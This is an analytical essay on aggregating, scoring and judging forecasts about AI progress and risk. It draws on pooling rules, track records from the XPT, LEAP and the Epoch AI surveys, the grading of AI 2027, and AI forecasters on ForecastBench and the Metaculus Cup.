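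Lohn's formula for probability is less convincing, because it leaves out ignorance. Suppose you have seen only one face of the die and it has a star. Then C is 1/6 and N is 0, so the formula gives a star a probability of 1, although five faces are still hidden. In his own example, the formula gives 1/3, but a person who thinks each hidden face is as likely to have a star as not would put the probability at 5/12. To get a single probability from belief and plausibility, a forecaster has to make an assumption about what is unknown, and that assumption will usually come from their world model. The three parts are therefore more informative than a probability calculated from them.

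Lohn concedes that experts would still be putting numbers on something nobody can know, and that they have less practice judging belief than probability. Two groups might also disagree about what counts as evidence. The concerned forecasters gave weight to long theoretical arguments that the sceptics distrusted, so one group might enter such an argument under C and the other under I. Those entries would still help readers see that the groups disagree about the argument's worth and not its content.

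### What strong assumptions cost

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that stronger assumptions let analysts draw more precise conclusions but make those conclusions less credible, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticises the habit of giving officials a single figure without saying which assumptions produced it. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which tells the US Congress what a law will cost over ten years and normally gives no range. Much of the debate about when AGI will arrive fits his description of "dueling certitudes", in which rival analysts make incompatible assumptions and each arrives at an exact answer.

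Manski starts with the data alone, finds the range of possible answers, and then adds assumptions one at a time. These assumptions can matter a lot when few people respond to a survey. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, or about 3%, completed the survey. If half of those 147 agreed with some statement, the share of all the experts who would have agreed still depends on what one assumes about the other 97%.

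| Assumption about the experts who didn't answer | Share of all the experts who agree |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% to 98.5% |
| Their share is within 20 points of the share among those who answered | 31% to 69% |
| Their share is the same | 50% |

The first row is perfectly credible but almost useless, while the last is exact but depends on an assumption about people who never replied. For the economists, Karger and colleagues took a position close to the last row. They gave more weight to respondents whose experience and region were under-represented, assuming that economists of the same experience and region think alike whether or not they answer surveys. The weights barely changed the main results, and the assumption is reasonable, but the survey answers can't confirm it.

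Manski's argument doesn't determine which row to choose. A planner who accepted only the first row would learn nothing from any survey with a low response rate, and for AI she would have to treat almost every date as possible. But the whole table is more useful to opposed groups than any single row, because each reader can stop at the last assumption she accepts and still agree with the others about every row above it.

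The same approach works for B and C, who both put the chance of high unemployment at 7.5%. Suppose a reader believes only that the chance of rapid progress and the size of its effect each lie somewhere between the two forecasters' figures. The lowest combination is C's mild effect with B's low odds, which gives 5.6%. The highest is B's severe effect with C's high odds, which gives 15%. She could not have learned from the two 7.5% forecasts alone that the risk might be twice as high.

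## Turning divided opinion into one number

A range such as 5.6% to 15% may be an accurate summary of opinion, but a cost-benefit calculation usually uses only one figure. *Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one. Different pooling rules can give results that differ by a factor of six when opinion is deeply divided.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people:

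mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle forecast once they are in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if their number is even. The geometric mean of odds turns each probability into odds, multiplies them, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

pooled probability = o / (1 + o)

In the adversarial collaboration, the 11 concerned forecasters ended with a median risk estimate of 20%, and the 11 sceptics with 0.12%. If every forecaster is assigned their group's median, the mean is 10.06%. The corresponding odds are 0.25 and 0.0012. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. If a safety measure were worth adopting only when the risk exceeded 5%, an official would adopt it based on the mean but not the geometric mean of odds.

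The two rules also react to different changes in opinion.

| Rule | 20% and 0.12% | Sceptics a hundred times lower | Concerned twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.06% | 10.00% | 20.06% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.70% | 0.17% | 2.75% |

The arithmetic mean hardly depends on whether the sceptics say one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The geometric mean does, but people are bad at estimating such small probabilities, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero whatever everyone else answers.

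The median of all 22 participants depends on the few people nearest the middle. At the end of the project, the most worried sceptic gave a forecast of 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%, so the overall median was 2.2%. It would have been the same if the other ten concerned participants had all answered 99%.

The rule for combining forecasts also matters in real surveys. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users whether this would happen before July 2025. The 73 forecasters had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 2.8%, almost three times as high. The choice of rule matters much less when forecasts are closer to the middle of the scale. For two forecasts of 30% and 81%, the mean is 55.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 57.5%.

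### Different facts or different models

The best argument for pooling is that people know different things. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, an example Aumann also used. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If they watched the same toss, the right combined forecast is 2/3. If they watched different tosses, they have seen two heads between them, and the right combined forecast is 3/4. Averaging their probabilities or taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 2/3 in both cases.

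When forecasters have separate evidence, the average is too cautious. They correct for this by *extremizing*, which means pushing the pooled probability further towards 0 or 1, often by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the coin example the pooled odds are 2 and the correct odds are 3, so the right power is about 1.585. Neyman reports that extremizing has improved pooled forecasts in practice, and that pooled forecasts need more of it when the experts' information overlaps less. Extremizing can also make a forecast worse, and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves only that, in its model, a small amount is more likely than not to improve the forecast.

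According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of close collaborators needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. The theory behind this advice assumes a common prior, meaning that people who have seen different parts of the evidence would agree if they had all seen all of it. Communities with different world models don't share a prior, so the advice does not carry over to economists and safety researchers forecasting AI, even though they look like widely different sources.

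What goes wrong without that premise is easy to calculate. Suppose two people share a prior, and their evidence is independent given whether the event will happen. The correct way to combine their forecasts is then

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂) / prior odds

For 20% and 0.12%, the result depends almost entirely on the prior.

| Shared prior | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
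| 0.1% | 23% |

If both people started at 50%, then both have found evidence against a catastrophe, so the combined figure should be lower than either forecast. If they started at 0.1%, then both have found evidence for a catastrophe, so the combined figure should be higher than either forecast. The real groups didn't share a prior, so no row of the table applies to them, and nobody can say whether to adjust their combined figure up or down.

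They had also spent eight weeks discussing the same arguments, so they had few separate facts left to combine. Raising their pooled odds to the power of 1.585 would lower the geometric mean from 1.7% to 0.16%, close to what the sceptics already believed, even though nobody had learned anything new. The same mistake is possible when people agree: if ten people read one METR report and all put some event at 70%, a pooled forecast of 95% would count the report several times.

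When the disagreement is about models, the mean has a clearer meaning than the other rules. Imagine a reader who thinks that either group's model could be right, and who gives the concerned group's model a weight w. Her probability should be

w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%

With equal weights, the average of the concerned model's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% is 10.06%. With a weight of only 10% for the concerned model, it is still 2.1%, about 18 times the sceptics' figure. A sceptic could object that his 0.12% already allows for being wrong. If so, he has given the concerned model at most a 0.6% chance of being right, which is a lot of confidence to have in a disputed view about an unprecedented technology. No pooling formula can supply this weight, but it gives the two sides something more specific to argue about than the risk itself.

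If new evidence triples everyone's odds, the geometric mean of those odds triples too, so people get the same result whether they pool their forecasts before or after updating. This is an advantage over averaging probabilities, where the order can change the result. But people who hold different models usually won't agree on how much the evidence should change their odds.

Members of most real panels differ in both the facts they know and the models they hold. An engineer may know about unreleased systems and an economist about how long hospitals take to buy software, and pooling can use both. A sensible procedure is to let members share what they know and forecast again before anyone pools the answers. Any remaining disagreement is probably not due to missing facts, so organisers shouldn't extremize when they pool forecasts that still disagree.

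### Whom to ask

Someone decides whom to invite before anyone chooses a formula. The next table shows the effect of that decision by varying only the mix of groups, assuming that every participant gives the median answer of their own group in the adversarial collaboration.

| Concerned share of the panel | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 10.06% | 1.7% | 10.06% |
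| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% | 20% |

As the concerned share of the panel rises from a quarter to three quarters, the mean triples, the geometric mean rises almost fourteenfold and the median rises by a factor of 167. An organiser who recruits through AI safety groups, or through a company that employs superforecasters, may therefore determine the result without intending to. There is also no correct mix, because even if the panel were a random sample of AI researchers, someone who trusts economists more would want a different one.

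*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) found a much smaller difference between two methods of combining forecasts than between groups of forecasters. The median expert expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. When the researchers instead combined every expert's full range of forecasts into one distribution, its median was 19.2%.

| LEAP question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
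|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

Superforecasters expected less than half as much from self-driving cars as the experts did, but almost twice as much from AI in drug discovery, so nobody could correct for this by assuming that superforecasters are always more cautious.

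Professional background explains little of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 (7.8%) showed statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are fairly small, so the tests could have missed modest differences. Even so, a panel that balances the four professions may not balance the opinions that matter.

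### The spread inside one group

In 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a probability of 60%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave at most 30%. Sarma and colleagues cite this split as a sign of uncertainty, but describe it as if everyone in one quarter had answered 81% and everyone in the other had answered 30%. Those figures are the least extreme answers in each quarter. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the top tenth of experts gave at least 95% and the bottom tenth at most 10%.

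The experts' reasons suggest that they disagreed about several things. They interpreted the same evidence differently. Those with high forecasts took AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a sign of rapid progress, while those with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career without a solution. They also read the question differently. People with high forecasts tended to count any real acceleration of human work as substantial help, and people with low forecasts set a stricter standard. Some of the latter added that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought made the early dates nearly impossible whatever AI could do. Better wording could remove the last two differences, but the 60% reflects all three.

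LEAP had not revised these figures by the spring of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the first question it repeated was the one about AI's impact on society. Then, in September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI also published a version of the proof that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, though controversially. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that nobody had yet independently verified the proof and that the institute that awards the prize hadn't accepted it.

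If the proof holds up, AI did in about a year what the median expert had given a 10% chance of happening by 2027. People with high forecasts had often named the problem. They cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. People with low forecasts mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. An official in 2025 could have learned which problem to watch by reading these reasons, but not by reading only "60% by 2040".

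### What each way of publishing hides

A single aggregate can be used in a calculation, but it hides whether people disagree and can be misleading about how their views change. In the adversarial collaboration, the mean of the two groups' medians fell from 12.55% to 10.06%. Anyone who saw only those two means would have thought forecasters in general had become less worried, but the sceptics' median had risen slightly.

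Separate group medians would have shown the gap and the opposite movements, because the organisers of that study formed the groups by opinion. On the Millennium question, opinion was divided within LEAP's professional groups, whose medians were similar and would have given a misleading impression of consensus. Group figures can also hide changes in individual forecasts. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact, the averages for experts and superforecasters rose, but 11% of those who answered both times lowered their forecasts by more than one level on the ten-level scale, and 15% raised them by that much.

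A full distribution shows the spread of opinion, but not whether it comes from disagreement or from doubt. A panel whose members are all unsure can produce the same curve as one whose members are all certain of different things, and a policymaker should probably respond differently to each. More research might help the unsure panel, while the divided one needs to find the specific points behind its disagreement. LEAP therefore separates the two sources of spread. Across its questions that ask for a range, 51% of the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. For the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also warns that a distribution pooled this way isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, because pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one.

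Publishers of forecasts most often leave out the reasons. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* criticises a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities for this. The paper reported substantial disagreement between professional forecasters and listed a few cruxes, but gave none of their complete arguments or models. LEAP does better, but its participants wrote 1.7 million words in three surveys, so most readers will depend on someone's summary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post on a later wave left out nuances that were in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter, since it sells superforecasters' services and the question was when AI would beat them, but any short summary is easy to criticise in this way. A summary of what "many" experts think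 also doesn't show how much each reason affected anyone's forecast. One remedy is to publish a few forecasts in full, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, which explains how one panellist answered the Millennium question.

Sarma and colleagues argue that officials should compare the models behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts. They want experts to make clear whether they differ about facts, theories or values, which they consider more useful than a consensus. The typical positions they describe also lead to different policies. A scaling maximalist, who expects AGI around 2030, would invest urgently in safety. A deep learning sceptic, who expects it in the 2050s or later, would concentrate on governing narrow AI and avoid preparing too much.

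If one forecaster expects AGI in 2029 and another in 2055, the average is 2042. That is the date forecast by a third group, who expect AGI after a few targeted innovations and advise building capacity steadily. An official who planned for 2042 would be following a policy that neither forecaster recommends, since the first would consider it too late and the second too early. Sarma and colleagues would have her test each plan against both forecasters' models and look for measures that do reasonably well under either.

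This is persuasive for plans she can adjust later, but some decisions can't wait, and money spent on urgent safety work isn't available for anything else. However she divides a budget, she acts as if each model had some weight. She could at least state the weights, so that someone who disagrees could replace them with his own. He couldn't do that if a survey organiser had already fixed them by deciding whom to invite.

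## What a track record can settle

An official deciding how much weight each model deserves could start with how well each side has forecast so far. To compare the sides fairly, she needs a scoring rule. The most common is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

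AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the XPT, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts had given 8.6%.

| | Forecast | Brier score if AI reaches gold | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |

The experts scored better than the superforecasters by 0.119. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have scored better by 0.007, a seventeenth as much. So someone who gives very low probabilities to dramatic events can hold a small lead for years and then lose it on one question.

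The Brier score is *proper*, which means that a forecaster can expect her best score by stating the probability she actually believes. If she believes b and reports p, the score she expects is

b × (1 − p)² + (1 − b) × p² = (p − b)² + b × (1 − b)

Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when p = b. If she believes the probability is 20%, she expects a score of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.1825 for reporting 5% to sound sober.

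This protection fails if somebody chooses the questions after the answers are known. If the list contains only surprising things that happened, a forecaster who gave every event a 100% chance gets the best score. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so two groups can't compare theirs unless they answered the same questions.

### The first 38 answers from the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public was much less accurate, scoring about the same as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

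Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that occurred. The first three are scores on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
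| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all the scores together. If they were independent, the experts' probabilities would make the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. The four probably count for little more than one result, which would favour the experts by a factor of two to four.

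On green technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate only on AI. A reader who cares only about AI might reasonably give the AI results more weight than the two groups' similar overall accuracy, but would then be relying on a handful of questions that stand out because they surprised people.

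Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and these rules are hard to beat on such questions. The median of everyone's forecasts did about one standard deviation better than a typical individual, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. If a rule with no world model does as well as the participants, we can hardly tell from their scores whose world model is right.

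The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, but the data would look much the same if good short-range forecasters had a little special insight into the year 2100. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and 38 questions measure accuracy poorly. If one forecaster's Brier score were truly better than another's by an average of 0.02, and the difference on single questions had a standard deviation of 0.2, luck would still matter more than skill after 38 questions. It would take about 400 independent questions to be fairly sure who was better.

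More questions of the same kind wouldn't help much either, because superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to many of the short-range questions even though they disagreed strongly about the long-range risks. For example, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the true number won't show which group forecasts better. A better question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but it wouldn't show whether AGI is dangerous, and the answer depends on one man's opinion.

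### LEAP's early results

LEAP has run for less than a year and a half, and most of its questions are still open. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of its forecasts, including his own, with what has happened since.

| LEAP question | Panel | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
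| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Well below Todd | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in the spring |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | Range included the result | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion (for frontier companies) | $100 billion by July |

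Every result in the last column is above the panel's forecast. But for questions with a deadline at the end of 2026, a forecast that was too low is proved wrong as soon as AI passes it, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. A count made before then will therefore overstate how often people underestimated progress. The first two results are too far above the forecasts for this to explain them.

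The result on work tasks is less clear. It appears to come from the question whose baseline roughly doubled after people had answered, so the panel may have predicted the growth correctly but from the wrong starting point.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that on a steady exponential path, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who treats early gains like these as small will keep being surprised a year later.

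The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". If OpenAI's proof survives review, Schmidt was right, but one correct bold prediction is weak evidence of skill when many people make bold predictions.

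### Benchmarks, money and the wider economy

The 421 people who took the survey that Epoch AI analysed were much better at forecasting FrontierMath results. The survey asked at the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most respondents came to it through the social network X or an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Some also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

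| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
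| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

These forecasters were fairly accurate on benchmarks, and their ranges were about as wide as they should have been. Their revenue forecasts were too low by almost half, and they were too confident in them. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. If they had started from the correct $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many of them assumed would have led to a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern.

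People can therefore be right about capability and wrong about its effects, and the effects don't all grow at the same rate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that AI models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except that revenue grew faster than either side expected. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

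AI companies can earn high revenue without changing the economy much, since the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July is about 0.3% of what the American economy produces. An economist who predicted modest growth and an engineer who predicted booming AI companies may both have been right so far, and each can point to a record that supports her. A single score that averages over both kinds of question would hide which kind each had been right about. Officials who want to know about jobs should look at who has been right about jobs. That record is short and has contained few surprises.

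Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. A difference this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. As in the XPT, short-range accuracy didn't separate people with different long-run views. That is to be expected if they disagree less about next year's benchmark scores than about what those scores mean.

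### Who chose the questions and who did the marking

According to Epoch AI, this survey was meant to track something close to the worldview of *AI 2027*. About half of its questions are about benchmarks related to AI research and development, and the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis. None of this makes the results wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor would have chosen other questions, perhaps about how many hospitals had changed their procedures. Those questions might have ranked the same 421 people quite differently.

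One team made the predictions in *AI 2027*, chose the measures and graded the results, all openly. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates a pace for each prediction, where 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario and 50% means that they are taking twice as long. In the scenario, the leading AI company was worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, which the team graded as a pace of 44%. Programming was further behind. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it only reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

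The team concluded that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. This figure depends on the averaging method. The team first averaged within categories, because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers less informative than capabilities. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The team also published these figures, so readers who disagree with its method can use one of them instead.

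In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and found a pace of 70% to 90%, centered on about 75%. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. That would have removed one of the worst results, so part of the improvement from 65% to 75% may reflect the change in the list. The biggest error on the new list was that the scenario had expected the public to care much more about AI by then. The team wondered whether it had picked a bad survey to measure this. It may well have, but people tend not to question the

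measure when a prediction comes true.

Kokotajlo calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%, so the choice between two ways of averaging can move the date by more than half a year. Yet he changed his own forecast by only one month in response to the grading. He and Lifland had written the scenario and graded it together, but their medians were still more than two years apart. Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, as Lifland and colleagues show in the same update.

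In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, AI's contribution to research had been well behind schedule, though the team measured it differently then. If the new estimate is right, the scenario's central mechanism is now doing better than its individual predictions. But the team's more careful forecasting model did badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up this large below 4%. Critics and supporters can both use this episode, because the scenario came closer to the new estimate than the model the team had built to improve on it.

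Some of the scenario's claims are too vague to grade. AI 2027 said that companies would update their models "frequently", and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* counted this as correct because releases had become more common. One reader had pictured a model that learns from the news every day or week, and would have given the prediction a B at best. The claim that matters most to people who worry about AI risk is that a model is aligned, and another reader pointed out that nobody can grade that claim until something goes badly wrong.

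Outside graders can be stricter, but they face the same difficulty. A June 2026 scorecard covered *Situational Awareness*, an essay series in which Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by 2027. The grader marked Aschenbrenner wrong for expecting secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. The grader also refused to count AI revenue as a success, despite favourable headlines, because it was well short of the figure Aschenbrenner gave. But the grader had to leave open the forecasts of AGI by 2027, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

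Todd's ranking is harder to check because he compared formal forecasts with public remarks he chose himself. He considers company leaders only a little too optimistic, and suggests that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. On the AI Futures Project's scale, that is a pace of 33% to 100%, so the leaders may well have been further off than *AI 2027*, which Todd counts among the most accurate forecasts. He is probably still right that most people erred in the other direction. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks past failures of prediction matter less than what happens next. That is good advice for readers who can judge the evidence themselves, but others may have little besides forecasters' track records to rely on.

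Track records are most useful when they cover a forecast's inputs as well as its conclusion. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model of when AI would transform the world. A later review by Scott Alexander found that she was close on company spending and the price of computing, but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between algorithms becoming almost four times as efficient and 243 times as efficient. She had taken her estimate mainly from one paper on an old image-recognition task, where most of the easy gains had already been made. Readers could therefore replace that one number and keep the rest of the model. Cotra came third out of 421 in Epoch AI's survey for 2025.

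### AI forecasters as referees

If every human grader belongs to some camp, perhaps a machine could grade instead. The main test of AI forecasting is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated set of automatically generated questions. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. All of them concern events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training.

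When ForecastBench started, superforecasters beat every model. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in 2026 they still led on both types of question. It uses the Brier Index, on which 50% matches a coin toss and 100% is perfect foresight. Good Judgment adds that the two types count equally towards the overall score, and that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons and database questions. The company has an interest in stressing this, but the limitation is real. Later that year, Astral Codex Ten reported that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, including those in ForecastBench.

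The best AI forecasters are usually ordinary models with a *scaffold*, a program that leads them through a long research process. They compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, that AI was in 40th place, and only two people and two AIs from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. Fifty questions are too few to rank forecasters who are close in skill, and Scott Alexander calls the contest a statistical dead heat.

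Professional forecasters working as a team still seem to do better than AIs. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes another Metaculus contest, in which ten professionals answered 99 of the AIs' 297 questions and beat the ten best AIs. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the gaps from earlier rounds, which grew from about 9–11 points in late 2024 to about 18–20 in early 2025. Much of the apparent conflict with the Metaculus Cup results may arise because the Cup compares AIs with individuals. In the XPT, a group's median forecast was far more accurate than a typical member's, so an AI could match the best individuals and still lose to ten of them together.

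*AI forecasting in 2026* also casts doubt on papers that claim AI has matched superforecasters on questions that had already resolved, because information about the answers can leak into the test. Profits don't prove that an AI is more accurate than people either. One founder told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. An AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes, so it can earn a lot without being more accurate than a good human forecaster on any given question.

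Even if AI has caught up, settling disputes about AI would require it to answer other kinds of questions, many of them conditional. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's report, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. Its experts expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. If AIs do well on it, they could help with conditional trees, because they can forecast every branch of a large tree for a modest price.

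Officials usually want to know what a policy would cause, which is harder still, because a conditional forecast also reflects whatever else tends to come with the condition. A forecaster can add conditions to hold more of the background fixed, but nobody can check the result in the real world, where only one history happens. The institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Success in the game would show that an AI understands the difference between conditional and causal questions, but not that it knows what a pause in AI development would do.

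These systems are weak at forecasting AI progress itself. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Some experts see nothing wrong with that forecast, since 5% events do happen and the recent surprises may all come from one correlated error. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly for AI. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration reasoned in roughly the same way, so an AI that forecasts like this already relies on the sceptics' position on one of the disputed points. Telling it to adopt the other side's outlook doesn't help. According to the institute's experts, it then raises all its AI forecasts without working out what the outlook implies.

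Long-range forecasts are almost untested for people and untested for AI. Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is encouraging only if they didn't all make the same assumption. The first AI explained that halving the rate would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". A reader who expects such an acceleration in the early 2030s can't use the 7%. She would need a fourteen-year forecast about AI that is conditional on that acceleration.

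## Who trusts whose forecast

Most people who read AI forecasts, including many officials, can't audit the reasoning behind a timelines model. They hear confident people contradict one another and have to decide whom to trust. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagreed, and looked for checks on experts similar to those jurors can make on witnesses. Jurors who didn't see a crime can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

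### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, their track records, their interests and biases, how many other experts agree with each, and what third parties think of their competence.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, because they usually depend on claims that only another expert can check. A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a practised debater can give the same impression. In the dispute over the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a reader who couldn't follow the mathematics could see that titotal had found errors and Lifland had admitted some of them. This is good evidence that titotal had studied the model carefully, but weak evidence about when a superhuman coder will arrive.

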